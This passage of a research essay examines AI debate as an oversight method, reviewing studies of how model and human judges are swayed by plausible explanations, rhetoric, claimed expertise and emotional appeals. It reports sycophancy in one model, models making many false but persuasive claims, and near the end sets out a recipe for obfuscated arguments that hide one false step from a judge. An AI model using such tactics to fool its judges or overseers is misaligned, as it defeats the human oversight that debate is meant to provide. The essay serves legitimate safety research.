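| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 17% | 11% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro* | 61% | 7% | 10% | 11% |
| DeepSeek chat | 69% | 76% | 59% | 16% |
| Magistral Small | 61% | 86% | 92% | 38% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 82% | 77% | 58% |

*Gemini 3.1 Pro in the last three columns.

When judges hear only one advocate, the weakest models are clearly less independent than the strongest. GPT-5.1 usually kept to its own view of the case, while GPT-5 nano sided with whichever advocate it heard. With two advocates, the weakest models look as independent as the strongest, but Suttle and Lillis conclude that some small models seemed hard to sway in that test only because they couldn't tell which argument was stronger. An opponent does protect such a judge from one-sided persuasion, but its verdict may be close to random.

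Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, rarely switched its answer when it read the opposing argument on its own, but did so more than half the time when the argument came as a user's objection to its earlier answer. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with the person they are talking to. Debate has an advantage over consultancy for this kind of judge because, with two advocates, there is no single user to agree with.

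The last column needs a correction for ordinary inconsistency. Without any arguments to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer to a case 92% of the time. At that rate, its answers could differ in up to about 15% of repeated trials, so its 11% isn't good evidence that order matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time, so inconsistency would account for about 6% at most, and its 18% probably reflects the order. Some judges leaned toward the first speaker and others toward the second.

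### Better points or better phrasing

An advocate might win because it raises a point the judge would have missed, or because it makes the same points more persuasively. To find out which, Suttle and Lillis gave some advocates a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, then set each one against a copy of itself that had no summary.

The copy with the summary won more often in all eight pairings of two advocates and four judges, with win rates from 51% to 68%. GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, gained more than GPT-5.1. Content therefore made some difference. But giving every advocate the summary narrowed the gap between them only slightly, if at all, which suggests that content was not the main reason some advocates beat others.

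The choice of advocate also tended to matter most in the American cases and least in the Irish ones. The models probably know American law best, so this too suggests that they were responding to legal substance. But the pattern was statistically significant for fewer than a third of the judge setups, and each jurisdiction had only five cases.

Two law graduates read 180 pairs of the same arguments and chose the one in each pair more likely to persuade a judge. Like the model judges, both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall. The model judges consistently rated GPT-4o lowest, but neither graduate did. The model judges may have been responding to something the graduates didn't value. But the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the 180 pairs, so their choices are a weak standard for deciding which arguments deserved to win.

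## The case that plausible argument is the greater danger

Sad stories and boasts about expertise are conspicuous, so a judge can learn to distrust them. A false argument that is coherent, stays on the subject and gives reasons is harder to guard against, because it looks like the kind of argument a judge should reward. Aristotle's apparent enthymemes were arguments of this sort. If this view is right, a rule against emotional and personal appeals would do little to stop a dishonest debater.

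The best evidence that plausible argument is the greater danger comes from Cai and colleagues, who tested AI judges that can look at images. They found that a coherent explanation makes a judge more likely to accept the answer it supports, a failure they call plausibility capture.

### One answer, several explanations

In the JUPE benchmark, a judge sees an image, a question about it and a proposed answer. The judge picks one of four verdicts, from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct", and the two favorable ones count as acceptance. It has no answer key, so it must check the answer against the image. The questions cover medical images, charts, and pictures that tend to make models describe things that aren't there. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 of the questions, 84 correctly and 96 wrongly.

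Fourteen judges from five model families then assessed each answer, first without an explanation and then with explanations of 80 to 100 words. The image, question and answer stayed the same throughout. One explanation was the reasoning trace GPT-5.4 mini wrote while working out its answer, and another was a plain justification it wrote afterward. For the persuasive versions, the model rewrote the trace using one of 41 techniques, such as flattery, threats or storytelling.

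The rewriting was fairly mild. For example, one question was about which country on a chart ended with the second-lowest GDP per person. The plain justification is that Ethiopia's line finishes just above Pakistan's, which is the lowest. One persuasive version makes the same point but describes it as a "shared, common-sense way of reading the graph".

The table gives the average rejection rates and two measures calculated from them, d′ (how well judges tell right answers from wrong ones) and c (how reluctant they are to accept an answer).

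| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.61 | −0.84 |
| Reasoning trace | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.63 | −0.88 |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.62 | −0.84 |

The judges' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by 12.7 points with a plain justification, 13.8 with a reasoning trace and 12.5 with deliberate persuasion. Persuasive technique therefore added nothing on average. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, because the judges also stopped rejecting many of the correct answers.

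The explanations made judges more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, and barely changed d′, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones. Cai and colleagues got the same pattern when they calculated the changes for each judge and averaged them. However, their 95% interval for the change in d′ with a plain justification runs from −0.16 to +0.26. Since d′ started at only about 0.54, a plain justification could have made judges noticeably better or worse at telling right from wrong.

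Judges accepted wrong answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect" 36% to 39% of the time once those answers came with a plausible explanation. Knowing the correct answer only partly protected them. On 70 easier questions, which the judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own, persuasive explanations cut their rejection of deliberately wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

Nobody rebutted these explanations or defended a different answer, so the experiment resembles consultancy more than debate. In a debate, explanations that helped both answers equally would cancel out, and the judge would have to rely on their own ability to tell the answers apart. That ability was poor here, since the judges accepted more than half of the wrong answers before reading any explanation. Giving reasons did not clearly favor the true answers either, so any advantage for the truth would have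 to come from the exchange between the debaters.

### Rhetoric on top of an argument

Several of the 41 techniques match Aristotle's appeals, at least loosely. The table shows eight of them, in the versions whose writer could see the image.

| Technique | Closest appeal | Fall in rejection of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Pathos | 15.2 points |
| Evidence-based persuasion | Logos | 14.9 |
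| Expert endorsement | Ethos | 13.9 |
| Negative emotional appeal | Pathos | 13.5 |
| Logical appeal | Logos | 13.1 |
| Authority endorsement | Ethos | 11.8 |
| Storytelling | Pathos | 11.6 |
| Positive emotional appeal | Pathos | 9.1 |

Emotional techniques appear at both the top and the bottom of the ranking. Cai and colleagues also had three AI models rate how much persuasive rhetoric each technique produced, on a scale from 1 to 5. Across all 41 techniques, the correlation between these ratings and the fall in rejection was 0.00. Threats got the highest rating and a technique that packs in information got the lowest, yet they lowered rejection by similar amounts, 15.2 and 14.4 points respectively.

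The judges also disagreed about which techniques worked. On a measure where 1 means that all judges respond to the techniques in the same way, they scored 0.14 when the writer could see the image and 0.16 when it couldn't. Each judge's own ranking of the techniques also changed a good deal between those two versions, so much of the spread in the table is probably chance. An experimenter who knew that an explanation was an "emotional appeal" or an "appeal to authority" could have predicted little about how far it would sway a particular judge.

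The experiment supports the claim that a dishonest speaker who already has a coherent argument gains little by adding rhetoric to it, but it doesn't show that rhetoric is harmless. The writer had to keep the original evidence in every persuasive version, so the experiment didn't test bare appeals to fear or trust. The rhetoric was also limited, with the most rhetorical technique rated just under 3 out of 5 on average.

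### What the judges noticed

A longer answer might look better whatever the extra words say. To check this, Cai and colleagues used an empty explanation that mentioned "key visual elements" without naming any. It made the judges slightly stricter, raising c by 0.08. They also used reasoning traces from other questions in the same field. These raised c by 0.95, and the share of correct answers that the judges rejected rose from 23% to 54%.

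The judges evidently noticed whether an explanation fit the question and supported the answer, but they often failed to notice whether it fit the image. This makes plausible argument hard to guard against, because a judge should normally give weight to relevant reasons.

Open models were the most susceptible, and their rate of rejecting wrong answers fell by about 20 points on average. The rate fell by 4 to 13 points for four of the six proprietary judges and rose for the other two. With a plain justification, Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 28.1% to 38.5%.

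The two exceptions arose for different reasons. Gemini 3.1 Pro became slightly stricter whenever any text came with the answer, even vacuous text, so the content of the explanations seems to have made little difference. Cai and colleagues ran every proprietary judge at its lowest reasoning setting, which is higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro than for the others, and this may also have helped. Explanations helped Luna tell right answers from wrong ones, but so did vacuous text. On a second set of questions, however, Luna accepted more wrong answers when they came with explanations.

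### Five instructions to the judge

Cai and colleagues tried to protect ten of the judges by adding one sentence to their instructions. Without explanations, these judges rejected 40.2% of wrong answers. Persuasive explanations cut this to 24.4%.

Telling the judge to be conservative about accepting answers brought the figure back up to 30.4%, and telling it to work out an answer first brought it to 27.5%. Warning the judge that the explanation might bias it, warning it that the explanation might be persuasive, and asking it to summarize the explanation first each changed the figure by less than a percentage point.

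Nearly three quarters of the gain from the conservative instruction came from two judges, Gemma 3-4B and Gemma 3-12B. The instruction also made judges reject more correct answers, so again it mostly made them stricter without making them much better at finding errors.

The other instructions did not get a fair test, because the judges had to reply with a single letter and could not write out their own answer or a summary. In a separate test, six open models could reason step by step before giving a verdict. Plain justifications still raised their ratings of wrong answers by 11.5 points out of 100, compared with 14.1 points without the reasoning.

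### Reasoning that a judge can read

These judges may be bad at checking images. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) reports a similar comparison with text alone. Its judges saw a model's answer to a factual question or a mathematics problem, with or without the reasoning behind it. On one set of 500 factual questions, the small model Qwen3-8B got 116 right and 384 wrong. The table shows how two judges assessed its answers.

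| Judge | Reasoning shown? | Wrong answers accepted (of 384) | Correct answers rejected (of 116) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 191 | 18 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 329 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 110 | 11 | 1.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 29 | 51 | 1.6 |

Seeing the reasoning made Qwen3-8B accept answers more readily and made it worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, accepted far fewer wrong answers when it could read the reasoning, and its accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84%. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can sometimes use the reasoning to find errors.

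The rejected correct answers suggest that Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose because it became much stricter with all answers, which helps when three quarters of them are wrong. Its d′, a measure of how well it distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, fell slightly. If most of the answers had been correct, the same change would have lowered its accuracy.

Better-written reasoning also swayed strong judges. Every judge accepted more of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers with the model's reasoning than without it. Tu and colleagues suspect that this reasoning looks sound even when the answer is wrong.

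They also tested what judges look for by inserting irrelevant statements, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, at the start of Qwen3-8B's reasoning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% when the statements were true and to 23.4% when they were false. GPT-4o reacted strongly to the interruption, but no more strongly when it was false. Such a judge would have little reason to suspect a dishonest debater whose argument flows well.

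### Persuading people with facts

People also respond to speakers who give them a lot of information. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to change their minds. The researchers tested eight prompts. A prompt to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, while a prompt only to be as persuasive as possible shifted them by 8.3. Some psychological techniques, including recasting the issue in moral terms, shifted opinions by less than 8.3 points.

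The number of checkable claims a model made explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between experimental conditions. These claims were often false. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the errors were a by-product of making so many claims, and did not themselves make the models more persuasive. When they told one model to invent information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. False claims also gave no extra advantage once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. This is only partly reassuring, because it suggests that a false claim persuaded people about as well as a true one.

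The information prompt's advantage may also depend on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested the same prompt on immigration and the minimum wage and found no overall gain over a plain instruction to persuade. The prompt made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive. Both experiments concern political opinions, which have no agreed right answer, and nobody disputed the model's claims in either experiment before the participants gave their final opinions.

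*How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?* (Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-3.5 tried to persuade a second model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, of 200 claims on controversial subjects. In some runs, a helper rewrote its arguments to include fallacies. When GPT-3.5 was the second model, it was persuaded in 37% of cases with the added fallacies and 29% without them. GPT-4 was persuaded in 67% with them and 37% without.

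Payandeh and colleagues say the models were 41% and 69% more likely to accept fallacious arguments, but their reported averages imply increases of about 28% and 81%. The models are now obsolete, and the claims had no right answers. The helper's list of fallacies also included appeals to emotion and authority, so the experiment can't separate the effect of bad argument from the effects of pathos and ethos.

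### What an opponent can attack

Supporters of debate can reply that argument is the easiest kind of persuasion to answer. Someone who argues for a false conclusion must rely on a false premise or a faulty step, or leave out something important, and an opponent can point out any of these. In the chart example, an opponent who thought Ethiopia was the wrong answer could name another line and say where it ends. An opponent has less to say against an accurate color photograph of a wound, which can disgust jurors even though nothing in it is false.

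Checking claims is also practical. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and in a sample its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. If an AI opponent can check claims this well, a debater who makes many false ones risks being caught.

The reply has limits. With the information prompt, GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation. At 62% accuracy, nine or ten of those would be false, and an opponent with a hundred words per turn couldn't answer them all. The opponent also has to recognize the errors, and Payandeh and colleagues noticed GPT-3.5 accepting fallacies that another copy of GPT-3.5 had deliberately written. In some arguments, even a capable opponent who knows the conclusion is false can't find the flaw.

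Finally, the judge has to check what the opponent points out. The JUPE judges could see the image and still accepted explanations that it contradicted. A dishonest debater can also point to evidence. On a set of questions about everyday scenes, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when they came with no explanation and 57.5% when they came with a plain justification. When Cai and colleagues also drew a red box around the object that the answer named, the figure fell to 50.3%. The box correctly showed where the object was, but not that it was the right answer. An opponent could draw a second box around the right object, but Cai and colleagues did not test how judges would respond to both boxes.

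## When a debater's credibility or emotion counts as evidence

A judge who can't tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one may look for other evidence, such as whether the speaker knows the subject. Aristotle thought audiences could reasonably trust speakers who showed good sense, good character and goodwill. Critics of debate think a dishonest debater can exploit that trust. Whether the trust is justified depends partly on how the speaker came to argue for their answer.

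### Questions to ask about an expert

In *On a Razor's Edge*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (2014) gives a simple form of the argument from expert opinion, in which we conclude that a claim is true because an expert in its subject says it is. Walton calls this argument defeasible, meaning it's reasonable to accept the conclusion for now, but new information can overturn it.

New information can undo an argument without showing that its conclusion is false. Walton borrows an example from fellow philosopher John Pollock in which an object looks red, and you then learn that a red light is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its looking red is no longer a reason to think so.

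Walton lists six critical questions for anyone who hears an argument from expert opinion:

- How credible is the source as an expert?
- Is the source an expert in the field the claim belongs to?
- What did the source say that implies the claim?
- Is the source personally reliable?
- Do other experts agree?
- Does the source have evidence for the claim?

These questions have subquestions, such as whether the expert is biased or dishonest. Some questions defeat the argument unless the speaker answers them. For example, if a listener asks what evidence the expert has, the speaker must supply some or give up the argument. But a listener who doubts the expert's reliability, or says that other experts disagree, has to support the objection.

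Walton's main example is a marble statue, either ancient Greek or a modern forgery, that the Getty Museum in California bought for seven million dollars in 1985. The geologist Stanley Margolis found that its surface had lost magnesium, and argued that this takes centuries, so the statue couldn't be a modern forgery. This was a sound appeal to expertise, because Margolis was speaking about geology and gave his evidence. It was still open to correction, and a marine chemist, Miriam Kastner, later produced the same kind of change in a laboratory.

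An unsound version would be a dealer's claim that "experts agree" the statue is genuine. Walton says failing to name the expert is one of the most common faults in such arguments. Nobody can ask an unnamed expert about their field or evidence.

### When pity and fear are relevant

Walton also rejects the textbook view that appeals to pity and fear are always fallacies. *Logic and Misery* (Hansen, 2000) explains that one kind of appeal to pity argues that the listener ought to help someone because that person needs help and the listener can provide it without too much burden. *Scare Tactics* (Snoeck Henkemans, 2001) describes a similar structure in fear appeals, which present a frightening outcome and recommend an action as the way to avoid it.

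Both arguments are about what someone should do, and a listener can question them by asking whether the action would work, what else it would cause, and whether there is a better alternative. Hansen reports that Walton considers an appeal to pity fallacious when it keeps people from asking such questions, for example because the speaker has staged it or timed it to rush them.

Deigh's review of Walton's book *The Place of Emotion in Argument* describes a sound and an unsound appeal to pity in the same trial. A lawyer asking the court not to send a client to prison can reasonably cite the client's poor health, since prison is harder on sick people. The hard lives of the client's ancestors are irrelevant, though a moving account of them might keep the jury from noticing this. Deigh adds that neutral language can also mislead, by giving a false idea of circumstances that really are terrible.

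An appeal to fear can give a reason to act without giving a reason to think a claim is true. Suppose engineers are inspecting a dam above a town of 4,000 people. "If it fails, these people will drown" is a good reason to evacuate while the inspection continues, but it is no reason to believe that the dam has a crack. *A Dialectical Analysis of the Ad Baculum Fallacy* (Walton, 2014), a paper about arguments that use threats, cites Kielkopf for this distinction.

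Most debate experiments have asked factual questions, in which pity and fear had little legitimate role. But if a judge must decide whether to evacuate people living below a dam, the danger to them is a good reason to require less proof that the dam is cracked. In signal detection terms, the danger justifies a lower criterion, c, though it doesn't improve the judge's discriminability, d′. The judge will then order more needless evacuations, and may be right to accept them.

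Whether an emotional appeal is relevant can depend on the judge's job. Hansen gives the example of a student who asks for a higher grade because failing would mean being sent home to a dire fate. Hansen argues that this plea is relevant to the professor as a human being but not as someone grading an exam. The judge of a factual debate is in the grader's position, because the verdict is supposed to record which answer is true.

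A relevant appeal can also be false. In 1990, while the United States was deciding how to respond to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, a witness known as Nayirah tearfully told members of Congress that Iraqi soldiers had taken babies out of incubators and left them to die. She turned out to be the Kuwaiti ambassador's daughter, a public relations firm had organized her testimony, and the story is now believed to be untrue. If true, it would have been relevant to whether the United States should help Kuwait. Walton hesitated to call the appeal a fallacy because a false premise is not a mistake in the structure of an argument. Hansen replies that on Walton's own theory an attempt to deceive is enough to make it one, but on either view Congress needed someone to check the story.

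### A claim to expertise from an assigned debater

Suppose a coin toss decides which answer each debater defends, and both debaters are copies of one model. Bob tells the judge that he knows passport rules in detail. This may well be true, but Alice has the same knowledge, and Bob would have said the same thing if the coin had landed the other way. Like Pollock's red light, the coin toss removes the connection between Bob's expertise and the answer he is defending, without showing that he is wrong.

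Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes this exact:

odds that the debater is right, after the appeal = odds before × (chance that a debater who is right makes the appeal ÷ chance that a debater who is wrong makes it)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. If honest and dishonest debaters both claim expertise 80% of the time, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.8, or 1, so the claim should not change the judge's opinion.

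Debaters with equal knowledge may still claim expertise at different rates, though. A dishonest debater has less evidence to offer and may therefore spend more words on such claims. Suppose dishonest debaters claim expertise 90% of the time and honest ones 60%. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6 ÷ 0.9, or two thirds. A judge who was 50% confident in Bob's answer (odds of 1 to 1) should drop to 40% (odds of 2 to 3) after hearing him claim expertise.

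The 40% applies before the judge knows whether Alice makes the claim too. The calculations below assume that each debater decides independently whether to make it. If Alice doesn't, either Bob is honest and made the claim while a dishonest Alice didn't (0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06), or Bob is dishonest and made it while an honest Alice didn't (0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36). The odds that Bob is right are therefore 1 to 6, so the chance falls to about 14%. If Alice also makes the claim, the chance returns to 50%.

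The same calculation applies to a sad story that has no bearing on the answer. In practice, a judge seldom knows how often each side uses an appeal, and a judge who has no idea which side uses it more should ignore the appeal.

### Chosen sides and checkable sources

The result changes if debaters choose their own answers, as they did in the original proposal. Suppose a model picks the right answer out of two 75% of the time. Its choice has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 ÷ 0.25, or 3, and should raise an undecided judge's confidence in that answer from 50% to 75%. Expertise now matters, because the choice of a model that is right 90% of the time has a ratio of 9.

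If two equally good models choose different answers, their ratios cancel and the judge is back at 50%. Walton reaches the same result for two experts who contradict each other with equal support. But if the 90% model disagrees with the 75% model and their mistakes are independent, the combined ratio is 9 ÷ 3 = 3, so the judge should give the better model's answer a 75% chance.

This works only if the models choose the answers they believe. A debater trying to win might choose the answer that is easier to defend, which would make its choice weaker evidence.

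A source that the judge can check is evidence even when it comes from an assigned debater. Suppose Bob says that the passport office promises delivery within two weeks. If the judge can open the office's web page, she doesn't have to rely on Bob. If honest debaters can produce a source that passes the check 60% of the time and dishonest ones only 15% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 4, and a successful check raises the judge's probability that Bob is honest from 50% to 80%.

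That ratio applies only to a source the judge has checked, since either debater can make up a citation. Even when the source is genuine, the judge still needs to ask Walton's questions about the expert's field, what the expert meant and whether other experts agree. Where experts disagree, both debaters can often find a genuine source, so the ratio falls toward 1.

### Why judges defer anyway

Deferring to experts is usually a good habit, because most experts have reasons for what they say. Walton adds that authority has a halo effect and that a layperson who questions an expert may seem presumptuous, so a clever speaker can cite an expert to make objections look foolish.

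Psychologists have found that people examine a speaker's arguments when they have the motivation and ability to do so, and otherwise rely on shortcuts, such as how expert the speaker seems. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, assumed that jurors are motivated to reach a fair verdict and tested how they respond when testimony is hard to follow.

The 54 mock jurors watched a one-hour video of a fictitious trial. A man said that exposure at work to industrial chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer. His employer accepted that he had been exposed, so the only dispute was whether the exposure had caused his cancer. Each side called one scientist. The defense expert always had impressive credentials and used technical language.

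The researchers varied the credentials and language of the man's expert. In half the videos he had degrees from prestigious universities and 45 published articles on cancer, and in the others he came from less well-known institutions and had published much less. He spoke either plainly, saying for instance that PCBs had caused liver disease in animals, or technically, with words such as "hepatomegalocytosis". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the plain and technical versions contained the same information.

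| Testimony | Expert's credentials | Jurors who sided with the man | Average estimate that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Strong | 91% | 96% |
| Technical | Modest | 64% | 49% |
| Plain | Strong | 64% | 53% |
| Plain | Modest | 83% | 70% |

When the testimony was technical, strong credentials made jurors much more likely to believe the expert and led them to rate the same arguments as stronger. When the testimony was plain, the expert with modest credentials did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

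The groups had only 12 to 16 people each. Cooper and colleagues report that the difference between 91% and 64% was highly significant (p = 0.001). But those percentages represent about 11 of 12 jurors and 10 of 16, and the same test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.18. The jurors' estimates of the cause are better evidence because they show a larger gap and contain more information than a yes-or-no verdict, though they still come from one small experiment.

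It also doesn't directly show that the jurors failed to understand. They scored about the same on a test of the facts whichever video they saw, although people in a pilot test found the technical version harder. Jurors may have remembered what the expert said without being able to judge whether it was right.

An opposing expert appeared in every version and didn't prevent the effect. But there was no cross-examination, so nobody challenged the man's expert on his credentials or asked him to explain himself. The jurors also had more reason to rely on credentials than a debate judge would, because lawyers choose their witnesses and a weak case may have trouble attracting a distinguished scientist. A witness's credentials can therefore be evidence about the case, but a debater's can't if a coin toss assigns the sides.

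### Research that supported wrong answers

A judge who distrusts a speaker's authority might try to check the claim independently. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelance workers in the UK time to do this. The participants answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer and knew that it was usually but not always right. They reported their confidence, researched online for about 20 minutes, and then reported their confidence again. Half also received a list of questions to investigate, written by GPT-4.

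GPT-4 was right 75% of the time. The participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, so their research left them no more accurate than if they had accepted GPT-4's answers.

On average, participants' research made them more confident in GPT-4's answers even when the answers were wrong, though their confidence rose more when the answers were right. One participant who had found nothing against a wrong answer wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Finding no objection to an answer is good evidence for it only if the search would probably have found one had the answer been wrong. The participants' searches often wouldn't have. For the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong, specialists thought only 39% of the lines of research it suggested would help a layperson discover the mistake.

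Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer but less confident on average, so the participants seem to have given too much weight to what they found. But there were only 12 wrong answers, so a few unusually misleading questions could account for much of the result.

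The participants had a single adviser rather than a debate, and the adviser had chosen its own answers. Trusting it was a good policy, because it was right three times out of four. An opponent might have pointed to the evidence that the participants missed. In a preliminary experiment with GPT-3.5, people who talked to the model were right 69% of the time, and those who also read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time. The model alone scored 75%.

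### Judges who know less than the debaters

Recchia and colleagues also reexamined an earlier experiment in which people working with a language model did better on factual questions than the people or the model did alone. The people who answered correctly had sent the model fewer messages, and those who sent none did best. This suggests that people relied on their own answer when they knew it and deferred to the model when they didn't, although harder questions might also have led to longer conversations. This strategy raises accuracy without requiring anyone to notice the model's mistakes. As models improve, people will less often know better than the model, and the strategy will become plain deference.

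Debate is meant for hard questions, where the judge can't follow all of the content. If Cooper and colleagues are right, difficulty has two effects in the simple model of a choice between two sides. It lowers d, the judge's preference for the true answer, and raises k, the influence of the appeal. For example, if only the dishonest debater claims expertise, the true side would win 68% of the time on an easy question, with d at 0.85 and k at 0.1, but 31% of the time on a hard one, with d at 0.2 and k at 1.

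Using a model as the judge doesn't reliably solve this, since claims of expert approval raised the scores that some model judges gave to wrong solutions. Having two debaters doesn't help either if the judge defers to whichever one sounds more expert.

At the earlier rates, dishonest debaters claim expertise 90% of the time and honest ones 60%. Consider a judge who understands none of the arguments, sides with the debater who claims expertise if only one does, and otherwise guesses. The honest debater alone claims expertise in 6% of debates, and the dishonest one alone does in 36%. In the remaining 58%, the judge guesses and is right half the time. The judge's overall accuracy would be 35%, compared with 50% from tossing a coin in every debate.

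## Which appeals an opposing debater can expose

A judge who sides with whichever debater claims expertise might stop if the opponent explained why that claim proves nothing. Whether such a reply works seems to depend on the kind of appeal.

To expose an appeal, the opponent must notice it and have room to answer it, even if the format limits her to a hundred words or to disputing one statement per round. The judge must then recognize her answer as decisive, and the appeal must stop affecting the verdict. If each of these four steps succeeds 90% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, the opponent exposes the appeal about two thirds of the time (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

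Debaters can't rely on the judge to notice these appeals, since only 30% of the people who judged the treated detective debates correctly named the treated side. But a model that argues well may miss things too. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models debated coherently and changed the minds of participants and audiences, yet couldn't show that they understood how good an argument was or whether it had supporting premises. An opponent with this weakness could write a fluent reply without noticing that a premise was missing.

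### A claim of expertise

Suppose a steel bridge on the only road to a mountain village has an official rating of 30 tonnes. The rating is correct, but it dates from 1962, and the judge, who isn't an engineer, can't tell whether it is too cautious. Alice argues for 30 tonnes and Bob for 40. As before, they are copies of one model, and a coin toss assigned their answers.

Bob begins by claiming expertise, saying he has studied the records of 2,000 bridges like this one and is confident that it will carry 40 tonnes. Alice's best reply might be: "I have studied the same records, because Bob and I are copies of one model. If the coin had landed the other way, he would be just as confident about 30 tonnes. Ask him which of those bridges carries 40 tonnes, and look up its rating."

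This reply should usually succeed because it is short and the judge can follow it without knowing any engineering, using only the rules of the debate. Alice still needs her own evidence that 30 is right.

Alice has a harder task if Bob never mentions his expertise and only sounds like an expert. He might say that "the governing limit state is flexural yielding of the stringers". Alice can explain that this means the beams under the deck would bend permanently before anything else failed, and point out that Bob hasn't said at what weight. A judge who can't follow either version may still prefer the one that sounds more professional, as the mock jurors did when a distinguished scientist testified in technical language. Alice would then fail to expose the appeal because the judge wouldn't recognize a good answer.

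### The village that needs the trucks

Next, Bob says that four hundred people live in the village beyond the bridge. Last January no truck got through for nine days, and an 81-year-old woman burned her chairs to keep warm. He says a verdict of 30 tonnes would leave the village facing another winter like that.

Alice might answer, "I don't dispute any of this. It's a reason to send two 20-tonne trucks instead of one 40-tonne truck, or to pay for a stronger bridge, but it isn't evidence of how much weight the steel will bear. And if the bridge gives way, nothing will reach the village."

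Alice will almost certainly notice the story, and she has room to answer it. The judge can probably see that the strength of the steel doesn't depend on how cold the villagers were. But the story may still influence a judge who agrees that it's irrelevant, making them reluctant to say 30 and inclined to read the remaining evidence in Bob's favor. In the research on civil trials, mock jurors who disliked a defendant believed they had been impartial.

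The two smaller trucks may be the most useful part of the reply, because they let the judge help the village and still give the right answer. Alice's final sentence is itself an appeal to fear. It counters Bob's appeal without exposing it, and on another question the honest debater might have nothing equally frightening to say. We don't know how much of the story's effect on the judge would remain after the whole reply.

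### A calculation with one wrong step

Finally, Bob presents a 200-step calculation that starts from the dimensions of the beams and ends at 40 tonnes. One step is wrong because it uses the strength of modern steel.

If Alice finds the mistake, she can easily reply, "Step 83 assumes modern steel. The builder's certificate from 1962 gives a strength a quarter lower." The judge only has to compare two numbers, and sympathy for the village doesn't affect the comparison. Software that verifies quotations could confirm the certificate's wording. In cases like this, supporters of debate are right that false arguments are easier to answer than feelings.

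Now suppose she can't find the error. She knows that 40 is wrong, because she has seen thousands of records and bridges of this age and design don't carry that much, but her objection fails because she can't turn this knowledge into an argument the judge could check. The best she can say is, "At least one of these 200 steps is wrong. I don't know which, so I'd give each of them about a half-percent chance." Bob replies that she has read the whole calculation without finding an error.

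Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, describe the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a few flawed steps make a long argument invalid. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are flawed, and the argument is too long for anyone to find them by checking steps at random. They encountered this problem when people debated physics questions in front of human judges.

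Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration concerns a number so large that nobody can factor it in practice. A quick test proves that it has factors without revealing them. The dishonest debater claims it has none, and splits this into the claims that there is no factor below some number X and none above it. At least one of these must be false, but if the honest debater could reliably say which, she could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to fool judges for long, because a judge could learn that testing whether a number has factors is much easier than finding them. They think dishonest arguments about physics are harder to tell from honest ones.

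They also give a recipe for building such arguments, which Bob could use as follows. He picks a statement that neither debater can check and that has about a 50% chance of being true, such as "the north pier stands on bedrock". He then makes two claims:

- The north pier stands on bedrock.
- If the north pier stands on bedrock, the bridge will carry 40 tonnes.

In formal logic, an "if" claim is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The bridge won't carry 40 tonnes, so exactly one of Bob's claims is false. If the pier stands on bedrock, the "if" claim is false; otherwise, the claim about the pier is false. Bob can split both claims the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time, and only one of the resulting claims will be false. After ten rounds of splitting he has 1,024 claims, and whichever one the judge examines is almost certainly true.

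The judge can't simply distrust long arguments, because honest ones can look the same. If Alice defended 30 tonnes with 200 correct steps, Bob could say that one was probably wrong but he didn't know which. Whether or not the argument contains an error, the judge sees that one debater trusts it and the other doesn't. A judge who checked ten steps of Bob's calculation would have only a 5% chance of finding the error.

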